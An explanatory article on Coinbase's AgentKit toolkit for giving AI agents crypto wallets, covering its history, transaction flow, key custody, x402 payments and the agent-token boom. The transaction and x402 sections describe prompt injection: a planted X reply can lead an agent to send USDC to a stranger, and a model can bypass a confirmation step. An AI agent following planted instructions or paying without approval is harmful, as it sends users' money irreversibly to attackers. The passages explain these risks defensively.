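# Coinbase AgentKit: giving AI agents crypto wallets

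## Why Coinbase gave AI agents wallets

AgentKit is an open-source toolkit that Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, released on 8 November 2024. Developers use it to connect an AI agent to a cryptocurrency wallet, so that the agent can send money, trade and issue tokens. Ten weeks before the release, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had publicly argued that AI agents got little useful work done partly because they could not pay for things, and that cryptocurrency would let them pay. OpenAI and the digital-identity project World later released unrelated products with the same name.

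### Wallets, keys and bank accounts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A chatbot can suggest a flight, but an agent with the right tools can also search the airline's site, fill in the form and, if someone has given it a means of payment, buy the ticket.

AgentKit puts that means of payment on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can normally rewrite. Anything the ledger records or executes is called "on-chain". Coinbase built its own blockchain, Base, on top of the older Ethereum network and designed it for low fees. A wallet is a blockchain address and the means of signing transactions from it. Signing requires a private key, a secret number that gives whoever has it control of the funds.

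Chainlink's *Automated AI Transactions Onchain* describes how the software composes a transaction, signs it with the key and then broadcasts it to the network, where computers called validators process it and update the ledger. The sender normally pays a fee, called gas. The transaction may move money, such as USDC, a crypto token meant to stay worth one US dollar. It may also trigger a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that can hold and move funds according to its programmed rules.

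Coinbase states in its developer documentation that "AI agents cannot get bank accounts, but they can get crypto wallets." A bank has to identify its customer as a person or a registered organisation before it opens an account, and a program is neither. A blockchain checks only that a transaction's signature matches the address, not who or what signed it, so a program can generate a key, derive an address from it and receive money there immediately.

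An AI agent cannot hold a bank account in its own name, but its owner can let it spend from theirs. An agent's Coinbase wallet also has a person or company behind it. The developer needs an access key from Coinbase to create the wallet, and Coinbase's launch post, *Introducing AgentKit* (2024), warns that use of the company's services may depend on completing its onboarding process. So the agent gains control over money, which is different from legally owning it.

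Controlling a wallet with a secret number, called a key, is also risky. Base's developer documentation page *Wallet setup* warns that any system with access to an agent's prompt history could extract a key from it, and that the owner of a compromised wallet loses the funds for good. Wallet services therefore keep the key on separate infrastructure, and the agent only requests transactions.

### Armstrong's argument

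On 30 August 2024 Armstrong wrote on X that Coinbase had seen one AI pay another in crypto for text generated by a language model. "They used tokens to buy tokens," he wrote, playing on the word's use for both crypto assets and the fragments of words that language models read and write. CryptoGlobe reported that the payment was in USDC on Base. In his post, Armstrong also recommended that combination to others, describing such transactions as instant, global and free.

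*First ‘AI to AI’ Crypto Payments Now Underway* (Rokhy, 2024) quotes Armstrong's argument that if you give an AI agent a task and come back hours or days later, it will not have done useful work. He blamed this partly on the technology itself and partly on the agent's inability to buy what it needs. Without a credit card, he wrote, it cannot pay for Amazon's rented servers, the code-hosting service GitHub or the web host Vercel. It also cannot pay for the flights and hotels it finds, paywalled scientific articles, paid APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data or services from another) or ads on X to promote its own posts. On this view, a wallet would let the agent pay for all of these.

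An agent with a USDC wallet can't buy from a seller that accepts only cards. Armstrong implicitly acknowledged this in his post when, according to PYMNTS, he told companies that sell services to prepare for their shopping carts to be "AI checkout enabled". In August 2024, he was describing a market that Coinbase hoped to create, and it still had to recruit both sellers and buyers.

There is a better argument for crypto here than the missing credit card, and Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) sets it out. Companies that sell data through APIs usually charge a monthly fee to a card, because a one-off sale of a scrap of data would not cover the cost of processing the payment. On a network like Base that cost can be less than a cent. An agent could then make thousands of tiny purchases from sellers with whom it has no subscription. This holds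 even if agents can use cards, since card fees would still swallow the small payments. (It also corrects Armstrong's "free". Gas on Base is cheap, and it is free to the sender only when somebody else covers it.)

Coinbase stood to earn from agents that used Base and USDC, because it operates Base and shares in the income from the reserves behind USDC. Armstrong used the post to invite companies that build language models to integrate Coinbase's wallets. The Defiant's *Coinbase Says it Unlocked First AI-to-AI Crypto Transaction* noted that the company had already announced an accelerator with $15,000 in grants for projects that combined AI with crypto wallets.

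Armstrong closed by asking how big the AI-to-AI economy would be in a few years. Less than two years later, it was still tiny. In May 2026 Fortune cited an estimate by the trading firm Keyrock that agent-based transactions had totaled $73 million over the previous year. Visa processes $14.5 trillion annually, about 200,000 times as much. The $73 million covers agents' transactions generally, so payments from one AI to another probably came to less.

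### Whether it was the first

Armstrong reportedly wrote of "our first" AI-to-AI transaction, meaning Coinbase's. Rokhy likewise wrote that the exchange had witnessed "its first". CryptoGlobe, however, reported that Coinbase had facilitated the first AI-to-AI crypto transaction ever, and The Defiant went further, reporting that Armstrong had called it the first crypto transaction of any kind without human involvement.

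The Defiant's version is certainly wrong, because trading bots had been signing blockchain transactions for years by 2024. Olas is a crypto project that builds software agents. Its company history, *The 2021 Origin Story* (2025), describes an agent it showed at a conference in Lisbon in 2021. The agent bought digital collectibles on-chain using a preset strategy, without anyone approving the purchases.

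Payments between programs also have a longer history. In *How autonomous agents use machine learning to transact on the Fetch.ai network* (2019), Fetch.ai wrote that its agents negotiated and traded data on behalf of their owners. *Trading Agent Competition with Autonomous Economic Agents*, an academic paper from 2021, presented a reusable software package for a society of agents that trade in pairs, using a blockchain as their financial system. Most of these agents were not language models, so they were arguably not "AI" in the sense Armstrong meant.

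Olas is harder to dismiss because its agents were buying much the same thing. A co-founder describes the arrangement in *The Prediction Agent Economy*. One group of agents opens betting markets on questions about current events. When a new market appears, "trader" agents pay another agent, called a "mech", in crypto to research the question with AI models and return a probability and a confidence score. The traders bet accordingly and learn over time which mechs forecast best. By Olas' account, such agents had been transacting with one another since 2023, at least eight months before Armstrong's post.

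Transaction volumes were also large. CoinDesk's *Olas' Mech Marketplace Enables AI Agents to Hire Each Other for Help* (2025) reported more than four million transactions in the Olas system by February 2025, over half of them between agents. But many people ran trading agents partly to collect rewards that Olas paid for daily activity, so the count reflects those rewards as well as demand. Humans also did much of the setup. Until February 2025, an agent could find a trading partner only if a developer had coded the partner's identity into it, and the co-founder wrote that the system "isn't fully autonomous".

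Armstrong's transaction may still have been the first with a language model at both ends. He described the goods as words passing from one language model to another, whereas the Olas traders had no direct access to a model and bought their intelligence from outside. However, in July 2023 Osuntokun and Levin (2023), in *AI for All*, announced tools from the bitcoin company Lightning Labs for building language-model agents that can hold and spend bitcoin. Someone probably had two such agents trade with each other in the thirteen months before Armstrong's transaction, though this is a guess.

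Nobody outside Coinbase can judge how much of the August payment was the AIs' own doing. The reports in PYMNTS, CryptoGlobe, The Defiant and Rokhy's article don't include the two agents' names, the price, or a transaction identifier that would let a reader find the payment on Base's public ledger. A model may have decided that it needed another model's help and looked for a seller, or a developer may equally have written both programs and told one to pay the other.

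The sample application in Coinbase's documentation for AI wallets is closer to the second picture. A developer supplies the credentials, and the program creates a wallet, funds it with free test currency, and sends one hundred-millionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency, to a user who has completed a task. The developer's code fixes the amount and the currency, and the recipient's address arrives with the web request, so the model chooses nothing in the payment step. The models may have decided more in the August transaction, but the public record doesn't show whether they did. The evidence only supports calling that transaction "Coinbase's first".

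Companies in this business still use the word "first" loosely. In December 2025, Fetch.ai announced the *World's First AI-to-AI Payment for Real-World Transactions* (2025), sixteen months after Armstrong's post and six years after Fetch.ai's own article about agents that traded autonomously.

### Based Agent

Coinbase's next step was Based Agent, a template for building an agent with a wallet on Base. Lincoln Murr, whom CryptoGlobe identified as a Coinbase product manager, published it on 26 October 2024. Truth Terminal, an X account run by a language model, had set off a rush into crypto tokens associated with AI that month, and Armstrong had offered to help it set up its own wallet.

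The template combined parts from three companies. Coinbase's software development kit created the wallet and made the transactions. OpenAI supplied the language model and Swarm, an experimental framework for running agents. Replit, a service for writing and running software in a web browser, hosted a copy that anyone could duplicate. Murr's announcement survives in *Introducing Based Agent*, a repost under the name lincoln.base.eth. It lists what a newcomer needed: an access key from Coinbase, another from OpenAI, and a duplicate of the Replit template. The code was in Murr's personal repository, not Coinbase's.

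Murr promised an agent "in less than 3 minutes". That is believable for copying a finished program and pasting in two keys, but it leaves out the time needed to get the keys. Moralis' *Building with Based Agent*, a guide from a blockchain-data company, says that getting them included opening a paid OpenAI account. A quick setup also didn't mean the agent would handle money sensibly.

Moralis described the template as an experimental playground where the agent could create a token, issue NFTs (unique digital collectibles), send assets to another address, check its balance, request free currency on a test network and generate pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase developer launches new tool to help users build AI agents* also listed trading, staking (locking up tokens to earn rewards) and registering a readable name on Base. A developer could also connect the agent to X and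 run it as a bot.

In one of the modes, the agent acted without human instructions. In Murr's demonstration video, as quoted by CryptoSlate, an agent in this mode "can just go off and do whatever it wants" on-chain. It could use only the functions a developer had put in the program, but the model chose which ones to use and in what order. An agent could have even less freedom. Moralis advertised agents that "think, decide, and act on-chain without human intervention", but the trading extension it built for the template bought and sold according to predefined logic. Still, no person had to approve transactions made with the available functions, so a developer who switched from the test network to the real one was letting a language model spend real money unsupervised.

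### From template to toolkit

Coinbase quickly turned the idea into an official product. Ecosyste.ms' *AgentKit*, an entry in an index of open-source software, dates the company's AgentKit repository to 31 October, five days after Murr's announcement. Coinbase launched the product on 8 November.

The launch post described both what AgentKit could do and what Coinbase hoped agents would do with it. Coinbase said that, from the first day, developers could build agents that transferred funds, swapped tokens, deployed new tokens and interacted with smart contracts, and that they could get one running in under five minutes. It then asked readers to imagine agents that monitor markets and trade on what they find, manage smart contracts without human intervention, handle complex financial operations, and link all this to social media, files and email. The post ended with the slogan that every AI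 agent deserves a wallet. In a disclaimer below it, Coinbase said that it might have a significant financial interest in the assets and projects discussed, and that the risk of loss in cryptocurrency can be substantial.

Many of AgentKit's actions were already in Based Agent. The larger change was that developers had more choice of model and framework. Murr's template tied the agent to OpenAI's model and framework, whereas AgentKit could be used with OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama. AgentKit also supported LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to outside tools, which Lightning Labs had chosen for its bitcoin tools the year before. A developer who already had a LangChain agent could therefore add a wallet to it without starting again from a template.

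Coinbase's *CDP Agentkit* describes the code at an early stage, when it supported only the programming language Python. A core package contained the on-chain actions and did not depend on any one agent framework. A second package connected these actions to LangChain, and a third let LangChain agents post on X, which the code still called Twitter. Developers could also write their own actions and add them to the core. Coinbase had added more ready-made actions too, so an agent could now buy and sell coins on Wow, Zora's token-launching service, and launch its own there. Each launch used a bonding curve, a formula in a smart contract that sets a token's price from the amount already bought.

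By 22 January 2025 Coinbase had added support for Node.js, which let JavaScript and TypeScript developers use the toolkit. On that date the repository had 158 forks (copies that other people had made to work on), according to Ecosyste.ms.

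## How AgentKit turns a model's request into a transaction

A language model can only produce text, so AgentKit provides code that can turn the model's requests into the signed transactions a blockchain requires. The code gives the model a list of actions, runs the one the model chooses, and has a wallet sign any transaction that results.

### The parts of the toolkit

A developer builds an AgentKit agent by combining a wallet provider with one or more action providers. The wallet provider holds the wallet or connects to it, and signs transactions. Each action provider gives the model a group of related actions, such as transferring tokens or borrowing from the lending service Compound. Coinbase's *Architecture Explained* presents these parts as interchangeable, so a developer can replace Coinbase's wallet with another company's and keep the same actions.

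Every agent framework expects tools in its own format, and AgentKit's extensions convert its actions into those formats. With the LangChain extension, one line of code turns all of an agent's actions into LangChain tools. Algithami's (2026) survey, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, cites a similar extension for OpenAI's Agents SDK. Another supports the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to tools. IQ AI's *AgentKit MCP Extension* explains how to use it to add AgentKit's actions to IQ AI's own agent framework.

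To write an action, a developer supplies a name, a description in plain English, an input schema and a method. The schema lists the arguments the model must fill in and their types. The method is the code that carries out the action, and it can use the wallet provider if it needs a signature. Coinbase's *Agents Actions* requires the method to return text, which the framework passes back to the model.

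The model receives each action's name, description and schema, but not its method. It therefore relies heavily on the description to determine when to use an action, and a vague description can lead it to select the wrong one.

### Sending 5 USDC

Suppose a user asks the agent to send 5 USDC to an address on Base. AgentKit's default actions only let the model look up the wallet's details, check its balance and transfer the network's native currency, which on Base is ether. USDC is an ERC-20 token, meaning its smart contract follows Ethereum's standard interface for tokens, so the developer must add the ERC-20 action provider before the agent can send it.

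The framework then sends the model the user's message and the list of actions. The model replies with the name of the transfer action and its arguments. In the version Coinbase documented in May 2025, the arguments were the token's contract address, the destination and the amount.

The model can get any of the transfer's details wrong. Anyone can issue a token and call it USDC, so the model must use the correct contract address. Coinbase later added a Python action that looks up the addresses of common tokens by symbol. The model must also copy the 42-character destination address exactly, because if it produces another valid address, the money goes there.

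Smart contracts count tokens in whole units of the smallest denomination. AWS's *TokenBalance* documentation page lists USDC as having six decimal places, so one USDC is 1,000,000 units. For 5 USDC, the transaction therefore has to specify 5,000,000 units.

In the May 2025 version, the model had to convert amounts to the token's smallest units itself, because the action accepted only those units. The code checked only that the amount was a positive whole number. If the model meant to send 5 USDC, the code would have rejected "5.0" or "-5", but it would have accepted "5" and sent five millionths of a dollar. It would also have accepted a correctly converted amount with an extra zero and sent 50 USDC. A model that assumed USDC has 18 decimal places, as ether does, would have tried to send five trillion dollars, but this would have done no harm because the wallet wouldn't have had that much.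 It is safer for the model to write "5" and for the code to look up the number of decimals and convert the amount.

Next, the method passes the transaction to the wallet provider for signing. If the agent uses Coinbase's server wallet, the request goes to Coinbase, which says it authenticates the request with the developer's Wallet Secret. This shows that the request came from a program with the right credentials, but not that the user wanted the payment. For example, an agent that reads replies on X might find one with instructions to send 5 USDC to a stranger. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. If the model follows them, the transfer is well formed and passes the same checks as one the user wanted.

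The network checks the signature, and the USDC contract checks that the wallet holds at least 5,000,000 units. An ordinary wallet also needs some ether for gas, so one that holds only USDC can't send the transfer. Once the network confirms the transfer, the sender can't reverse it.

Finally, the method returns a message with the result or the details of an error, and the model tells the user what happened. The model's report might be wrong, but the user can check it against the public ledger. A connection lost after the transaction has gone out is more troublesome, because the model may receive an error, try again and pay twice. AgentKit guards against the equivalent problem in wallet creation by letting the developer attach a label, called an idempotency key, so that a repeated request returns the same wallet. The transfer action did not accept such a key, so a careful developer would have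 the program look for the first payment before retrying.

### What else the model can do

Coinbase's documentation for version 0.7.4 of the Python toolkit lists dozens of actions. An agent can ask for the price of a swap between two tokens and then make the swap. The swap action also handles token approvals, which let a smart contract take tokens from the wallet. The Compound actions let the agent deposit collateral and borrow against it. Another action lets it create a memecoin, a token with no purpose beyond trading and fun.

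Some actions have little to do with blockchains. The agent can post on X and reply to posts. It can rent graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, through a company called Hyperbolic, which partly addresses Armstrong's complaint that agents couldn't rent servers. It can also log in to a remote computer, run shell commands and transfer files. An agent with all these actions could create a coin and advertise it, or rent a machine and run software on it, without a person approving each step.

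The developer decides which actions the agent has, and adds them by the group. The remote-access group, for instance, includes harmless actions such as checking the status of a connection, but also one that runs shell commands. A developer who wants only some of a group's actions has to filter out the rest or write a narrower provider.

The available actions also depend on the programming language. Socket's *@coinbase/agentkit*, a security company's August 2025 copy of the TypeScript documentation, lists no remote shell or Hyperbolic rentals. It includes more actions for launching coins, plus one for listing NFTs for sale and another for moving tokens between blockchains.

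### Where the private key sits

In all of AgentKit's wallet arrangements, code outside the model does the signing. They differ in where that code keeps the key.

The simplest option is a local key, which the developer stores on the machine that runs the agent, typically in an environment variable, a setting that the program reads when it starts. Anyone who breaks into the machine can copy the key and empty the wallet from anywhere. The model doesn't normally see the key, but it could if the developer gave the agent a tool for reading local files or settings. The sample code in the TypeScript documentation includes a complete private key. The sample runs on a test network, where the currency is worthless, but if someone reused that key for a wallet with real money, any reader of the documentation could take the money.

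Coinbase's server wallet keeps the key off the developer's machine. Coinbase's *Security* describes an enclave, an isolated computing environment on Amazon's servers, that generates the key and signs with it. The enclave has no permanent storage or outside network connection, and even an administrator cannot log in. Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* states that nobody, including Coinbase, sees the unencrypted key.

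The developer's machine still holds the credentials for requesting signatures, and a thief who takes them can spend the money without the private key. The enclave helps because a developer who notices in time can replace the stolen credentials and keep the wallet, whereas a thief with the private key could keep spending from the address for as long as it held anything.

AgentKit also supports smart wallets, in which the funds are held by a smart contract that an owner controls. The owner can be a local private key or a server wallet, so choosing a smart wallet doesn't determine where the key is stored. Smart wallets add features such as bundling several operations into one and letting someone else pay the gas.

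Algithami classifies AgentKit's custody as "MPC/Delegated". MPC, or multi-party computation, lets several parties sign together without any one of them holding the whole key. That label fits an older Coinbase product better than the current one. Coinbase's *Wallet Types* distinguishes wallets whose key only the developer controlled from wallets that needed both Coinbase and the developer to sign. Coinbase used MPC for the second kind. The newer server wallets rely on enclaves, and The Block's *Coinbase unveils CDP Wallets offering 'full control' without key management* contrasts them with MPC wallets. The distinction matters because an enclave concentrates trust in one provider and its hardware, while MPC spreads it among the holders of the key's parts, as Algithami notes elsewhere in the survey.

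The MPC label also doesn't fit the template that many beginners used, the Replit version of AgentKit's LangChain chatbot. On its first run, the chatbot created a wallet and saved it in a file named wallet_data.txt so that the agent could keep the same wallet when it restarted. Base warned that the file contained the private key and that developers shouldn't use this setup in production.

Base says in its 2026 quickstart that the agent "never touches private keys directly", although the program saves its wallet locally on the first run. A saved wallet need not include a private key. When a developer exports a Coinbase smart wallet, for example, the data consists of a name and two addresses, which a thief could not use to take the funds. Developers should check whether their file contains a key before they put real money in the wallet.

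### Paying for a web request

An agent that buys data from a website needs to know the price and whom to pay. Coinbase's x402 standard includes this information in the ordinary exchange between a program and a web server. Its name comes from 402, the web's response code for "payment required".

Say that a weather service charges one cent for a forecast:

1. The agent requests the forecast as it would any web page.
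2. The server replies with code 402 and the payment details, including the price (10,000 units of USDC) and the recipient's address.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached, and the server checks the payment and returns the forecast.

The agent needs no account with the weather service, but it must place some trust in it. A dishonest server could take the cent and return a useless forecast, and there is no card company to reverse the charge.

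AgentKit gives the model two ways to handle this exchange. In the first, one action makes the request and returns the payment details to the model, and a separate action pays and retries the request. Between the two actions, the model can show the user the price and ask for permission. The second way uses a single action that makes the request, pays automatically and retries. In its Python description of this action, Coinbase tells the model to use it only "when explicitly told to skip the confirmation flow".

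That sentence is an instruction to a language model, which may misread it or follow a planted instruction instead. Even in the two-step version, the model receives the payment details and could call the second action immediately, without the user's approval. A developer who needs a real confirmation has to make the program wait for the user's answer before it signs. Base has since built a tool that does this. According to Base's *send tokens*, the tool prepares the transfer but sends nothing until the user has opened a link and approved it.

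### Which limits apply by default

Algithami describes AgentKit as separating the agent's reasoning from its authority to sign, with authorization controls that operate "outside the model loop". This is correct about signing, but if the wallet signs every properly authenticated request, the model still decides how much to spend and whom to pay. Controlling those decisions from outside the model requires a rule for rejecting requests.

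By default, Coinbase's wallets in AgentKit connect to a test network, and a new agent gets only the basic wallet actions. A developer has to change the network before the agent can spend real money, and add actions before it can do much more than send ether.

Coinbase's *Wallet Management* lists settings for credentials, the network and the wallet's address, but none for a maximum payment or a list of approved recipients. Unless the developer adds a limit elsewhere, the agent can apparently spend whatever is in the wallet. Base's launch guide also suggests this, because it tells developers to check that they have configured transaction limits before they deploy an agent with real money.

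Coinbase's *Server Wallets* advertises rules that restrict payments to approved addresses, cap transaction amounts, limit how often transactions happen and block suspicious ones. The wallet service can enforce these rules whatever the model requests, so they would stop a prompt injection from making the agent send more than the cap or pay an unapproved address. They don't apply to transactions signed with a local key, because those never pass through Coinbase's wallet service. A developer who uses a local key has to write the limits into the agent's own code or a smart contract.

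Algithami's survey of 20 systems gives AgentKit full marks for policy enforcement and for previewing and simulating transactions. But a full mark means only that developers can use the feature without much extra work, and Algithami cautions that it doesn't make a system secure by default. A developer could therefore still build an AgentKit agent with no spending limit. The survey also lists overly broad permissions, granted to speed up automation, among the main remaining risks of such toolkits.

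A developer who uses a smart wallet can name a paymaster, a service that pays the wallet's gas. This makes the agent easier to run because the user doesn't have to keep ether in the wallet. But it can also loosen control slightly, because running out of ether no longer stops the agent. If the agent gets stuck in a loop, it can keep making transactions at the sponsor's expense until the sponsor cuts it off.

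Spend permissions give the user more control. The user keeps the money in a smart account and grants the agent's wallet permission to spend some of it, so the user doesn't have to hand over a large balance in advance. AgentKit's TypeScript version has one action that lists the agent's spend permissions and another that uses them. Because the user's account grants the permission, the model's requests cannot enlarge it. The permission doesn't restrict money already in the agent's own wallet, so the arrangement works best if the user keeps that wallet nearly empty.

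## What agents did with their wallets

When Coinbase released AgentKit in November 2024, traders were already buying agent tokens, crypto tokens issued by an AI agent or marketed around one. The boom had started about four weeks earlier around an agent that could not sign a transaction.

### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher and self-described performance artist, made Truth Terminal by further training Meta's openly available Llama model on about 500 megabytes of text. The training used conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Pirate Wires reports that Ayrey gave the model an X account in July 2024, where it kept returning to a mock religion that two copies of Claude had invented around an obscene image from the early web. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen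 sent the model $50,000 in bitcoin.

Around 10 October an anonymous person created GOAT, a token named after the religion, on Pump.fun, a site for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain. Blockworks' *Thursday partially sentient mailbag* says that someone, most likely the token's creator, then pointed it out to Truth Terminal on X, and the bot began promoting it. According to Haig's *Coinbase Unveils Platform For Deploying AI Agents As Boom Continues*, GOAT's market value (its price times the number of tokens) was about $5,000 at launch. Two weeks later it was $711 million, and it eventually peaked at $1.3 billion.

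Ayrey controlled Truth Terminal's wallet, and Andreessen acknowledged that sending money to the bot was equivalent to sending it to Ayrey. On 24 October the bot's Solana wallet held about $1.4 million in GOAT and, at market prices, $8 million in other tokens. People had donated many of those other tokens hoping that the bot's attention would raise their price.

On 23 October, Truth Terminal posted that it had no autonomy because it had no wallet. Unchained reported that Armstrong replied within minutes, asking whether it wanted a wallet that it controlled itself, so that it could send money and trade. The bot asked in reply what species "Russell" was. Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog, and the price of RUSSELL, a dog-themed token on Base, jumped. Armstrong repeated his offer.

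The bot could move a price with one odd question, but people did nearly everything else. Ayrey told Agnew that he chose among the model's possible continuations, so he was editing the posts as well as holding the money. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reported that Ayrey also handled a later sale of the bot's holdings in another token, Fartcoin. AgentKit played no part in GOAT's launch, because Coinbase hadn't released it yet.

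### The agent-token market

Launch platforms soon made it easy to give any agent a token. Virtuals Protocol, which runs mainly on Base and has its own framework for building agents, began selling agent tokens on bonding curves in October 2024. It routes trading in those tokens through its own currency, VIRTUAL, so demand for any agent's token also creates demand for VIRTUAL. VIRTUAL gained 3,500% in 2024 and then lost 73%, according to ForkLog.

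Clanker, an agent on Base, is dedicated to issuing tokens. A user tells it what token to create, and Clanker deploys it. It has handled thousands of launches, according to *코인베이스, AI 에이전트 결제 1억7600만 건인데 거래액은 7300만 달러 그쳐* (채, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site Wikitree. It is not clear which toolkit Clanker runs on. Another famous project, ai16z, used the open-source framework Eliza, later called ElizaOS. It raised money through a token for a fund that an AI version of Andreessen was supposed to manage. When traders rushed to invest that October, the fund's FAQ still described autonomous trading as coming in the near future.

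Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* puts the sector's peak market cap at about $20 billion on 6 January 2025, two months after AgentKit's release. It then fell 43.5%, to $11.3 billion, in about a week. The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025) put the sector's market cap at $12.55 billion on 13 January and reported that ai16z's token had fallen from $2.26 to $1.10 in seven days.

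*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey with data updated to 1 September 2026, counted 979 tokens worth $16.03 billion. That total doesn't by itself show a recovery, because the survey also covers whole blockchains and computing networks, such as NEAR Protocol, and infrastructure accounts for about three quarters of the value. The 185 projects whose agents trade or manage money were worth about $940 million in total, an average of $5.1 million each. The median token in the survey was worth $234,397.

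Shen and colleagues also followed a fixed group of 275 tokens starting in April 2025, after the crash. By September 2026 the group had lost 36.4% of its value, though 195 of the tokens were still trading.

### Issuing a token with AgentKit

The model launches a token on Zora's Wow service by calling an AgentKit action with the token's name and ticker symbol. Wow's smart contract then creates the token and a bonding curve that will buy and sell it.

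A bonding curve lets trading start before there are any other buyers or sellers, because the contract takes the other side of each trade. In a simple version, the amount of ETH (ether) multiplied by the number of unsold tokens stays constant. If it starts with 10 ETH and 1,000 million tokens, the product is always 10,000, counting tokens in millions. The 10 ETH are "virtual", meaning they set the opening price but nobody has deposited them or can withdraw them.

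A first buyer pays 1 ETH. The curve now has 11 ETH, so it must have 10,000 ÷ 11 = 909.1 million tokens, and the buyer receives the other 90.9 million. A second buyer then pays 5 ETH and receives 284.1 million, paying on average 60% more per token. If the first buyer now sells, followed by the second, the trades go like this, ignoring fees:

| Event | ETH on the curve | Unsold tokens (millions) | ETH per million tokens |
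|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Launch | 10.00 | 1,000.0 | 0.0100 |
| First buyer pays 1 ETH | 11.00 | 909.1 | 0.0121 |
| Second buyer pays 5 ETH | 16.00 | 625.0 | 0.0256 |
| First buyer sells for 2.03 ETH | 13.97 | 715.9 | 0.0195 |
| Second buyer sells for 3.97 ETH | 10.00 | 1,000.0 | 0.0100 |

The first buyer makes 1.03 ETH, and the second loses the same amount. If the second buyer had sold first, both would have got their money back. The curve produces no income, so one buyer can profit only from what another pays in.

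The example also shows why market values in the billions can mislead. After the second purchase, the price multiplied by all 1 billion tokens gives a market value of 25.6 ETH, but the buyers have paid in only 6 ETH and together can take out no more than that.

Pump.fun, where GOAT started, uses this kind of curve. *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (2026) simulates it with a billion tokens and 30 virtual SOL (Solana's currency). Wow used a different formula, in which the price rose exponentially with the number of tokens sold, so each extra million raised it by the same percentage. Wow also charged a trading fee. These differences would change the amounts in the table, but a late buyer would still depend on someone buying after them.

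Tokens that sell well enough usually move from the curve to an open exchange, but few reach one. *Names without information* (2026) examined 458,174 tokens that people launched between February and June 2026 on Four.meme, a similar platform that is not specifically for agents, and found that 99.61% never reached an open exchange. The study traced the launches to about 9,100 operators, an average of 50 tokens each, so mass-producing tokens doesn't require a language model.

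### Agents or promoters?

An agent can launch and advertise a token through AgentKit, but getting people to buy it is harder than choosing a name and symbol.

The best evidence that agents did more comes from Clawdbot, an agent that combined Clanker with the trading assistant Bankr. 채 reports that Clawdbot earned about $100,000 in trading fees overnight in January 2026, then deployed a contract that locked up the money. It is unclear how much of this a person directed.

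*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined ten prominent projects that presented themselves as AI investment agents. Three traded with pooled money, two moved deposits between yield-earning services, and five only gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had public wallets, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent or a person had initiated the transactions, since a developer can sign with the agent's key.

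An "agent" may have no ability to trade. In ElizaOS, for example, trading functions are optional plugins, so a developer can launch a token around an agent that only chats. On the available evidence, people rather than agents issued and promoted most of the boom's best-known tokens, and the agents served mainly as characters and as a reason to buy.

### Who gained and who lost

Yu and colleagues measured gains and losses for 925,323 holders of tokens linked to 11 agent treasuries on Solana. The treasuries had over $30 million in unrealized gains, while the holders had lost a combined $191.7 million, an average of about $207 each. The top 1% of wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains, so the wallets that lost money must have lost about $2.4 billion in total. The median return was negative on every platform, and the tokens had fallen an average of 93% from their highest prices.

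These treasuries were on Solana, and none is known to have used AgentKit, so the figures describe the boom rather than Coinbase's product. Two of the three researchers work at the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital and therefore have little reason to exaggerate the losses.

Defenders of agent tokens argue that the tokens fund things nobody else would. Andreessen imagined a blockchain version of GoFundMe in which people pay an AI bot to cure their cancer. A token can raise money from strangers without a bank or a venture capitalist, and trading fees can give the developer an income. Yu and colleagues are also fairly sympathetic, seeing the losses as typical of a first-generation market, where anyone can experiment before standards exist.

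The fees are real income, as Clawdbot's $100,000 shows, but they depend on how much people trade the token. A useless agent will therefore earn more than a useful one if its token is traded more. The token's price is also a poor guide to how much money an agent manages. Yu and colleagues found tokens whose market value was over 10,000 times the assets in the treasury, whereas the ratio for established decentralised-finance services was below one.

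Shen and colleagues' data give little support to the idea that agent developers need tokens to keep working. Developers had updated 227 (62%) of the 364 projects with both a token and public code in the previous 180 days, and 266 (60%) of the 441 with public code but no token. The comparison is rough, because the tokenless projects were all less than 17 months old, and new projects are more likely to be active. Developers were still working on 107 of the projects with tokens although the token had fallen below $1 million.

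### Quieter uses

Some agents use wallets to handle routine financial tasks. The platform Griffain, for example, lets people set up agents that buy a token at regular intervals, sell when a target is reached, or deposit idle money where it earns interest.

Giza's agents move users' deposits between lending and other yield services on Base. In November 2025, Giza had 30,000 agents managing about $6.9 million, or about $230 each. The sums are small, but users have a clear reason to want an agent, because interest rates change constantly and checking them is tedious. The agents also don't need a token or an audience.

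The case for letting the model pick trades is weaker. Core contributors to ElizaOS told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialised information. In one experiment the paper cites, most language-model agents did not beat buying and holding American blue-chip stocks over four months. Newer models may do better, though any edge shrinks as other traders get the same models.

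Chat assistants let a person describe a transaction instead of working through several websites. A user can ask Hey Anon or Wayfinder to move a token to another blockchain, and the software works out the steps. TrueNorth suggests trades but requires the user to approve them. In 2026 Coinbase released a separate product, Coinbase for Agents, which connects ChatGPT or Claude to its own limited crypto portfolio. A user can ask the assistant to study past prices, devise a strategy and repeat the trades for a set period.

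Agents can also buy data and computing, the use that Armstrong stressed in August 2024. They can buy queries from Dune, a blockchain-data company, without an account, at five cents a credit, through Stripe and Tempo's rival to x402. The automation company Apify accepts x402 payments for 20,000 of its tools, and Coinbase arranged with Amazon's cloud business for agents to pay for the computing they use.

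It is not known how many of these services use AgentKit, if any.

### How many people use AgentKit?

Public evidence of AgentKit's own adoption is limited. On 22 January 2025, less than three months after Coinbase created the repository, it had 240 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and 158 forks. Those numbers are respectable for a new developer tool but small compared with a $20 billion token market.

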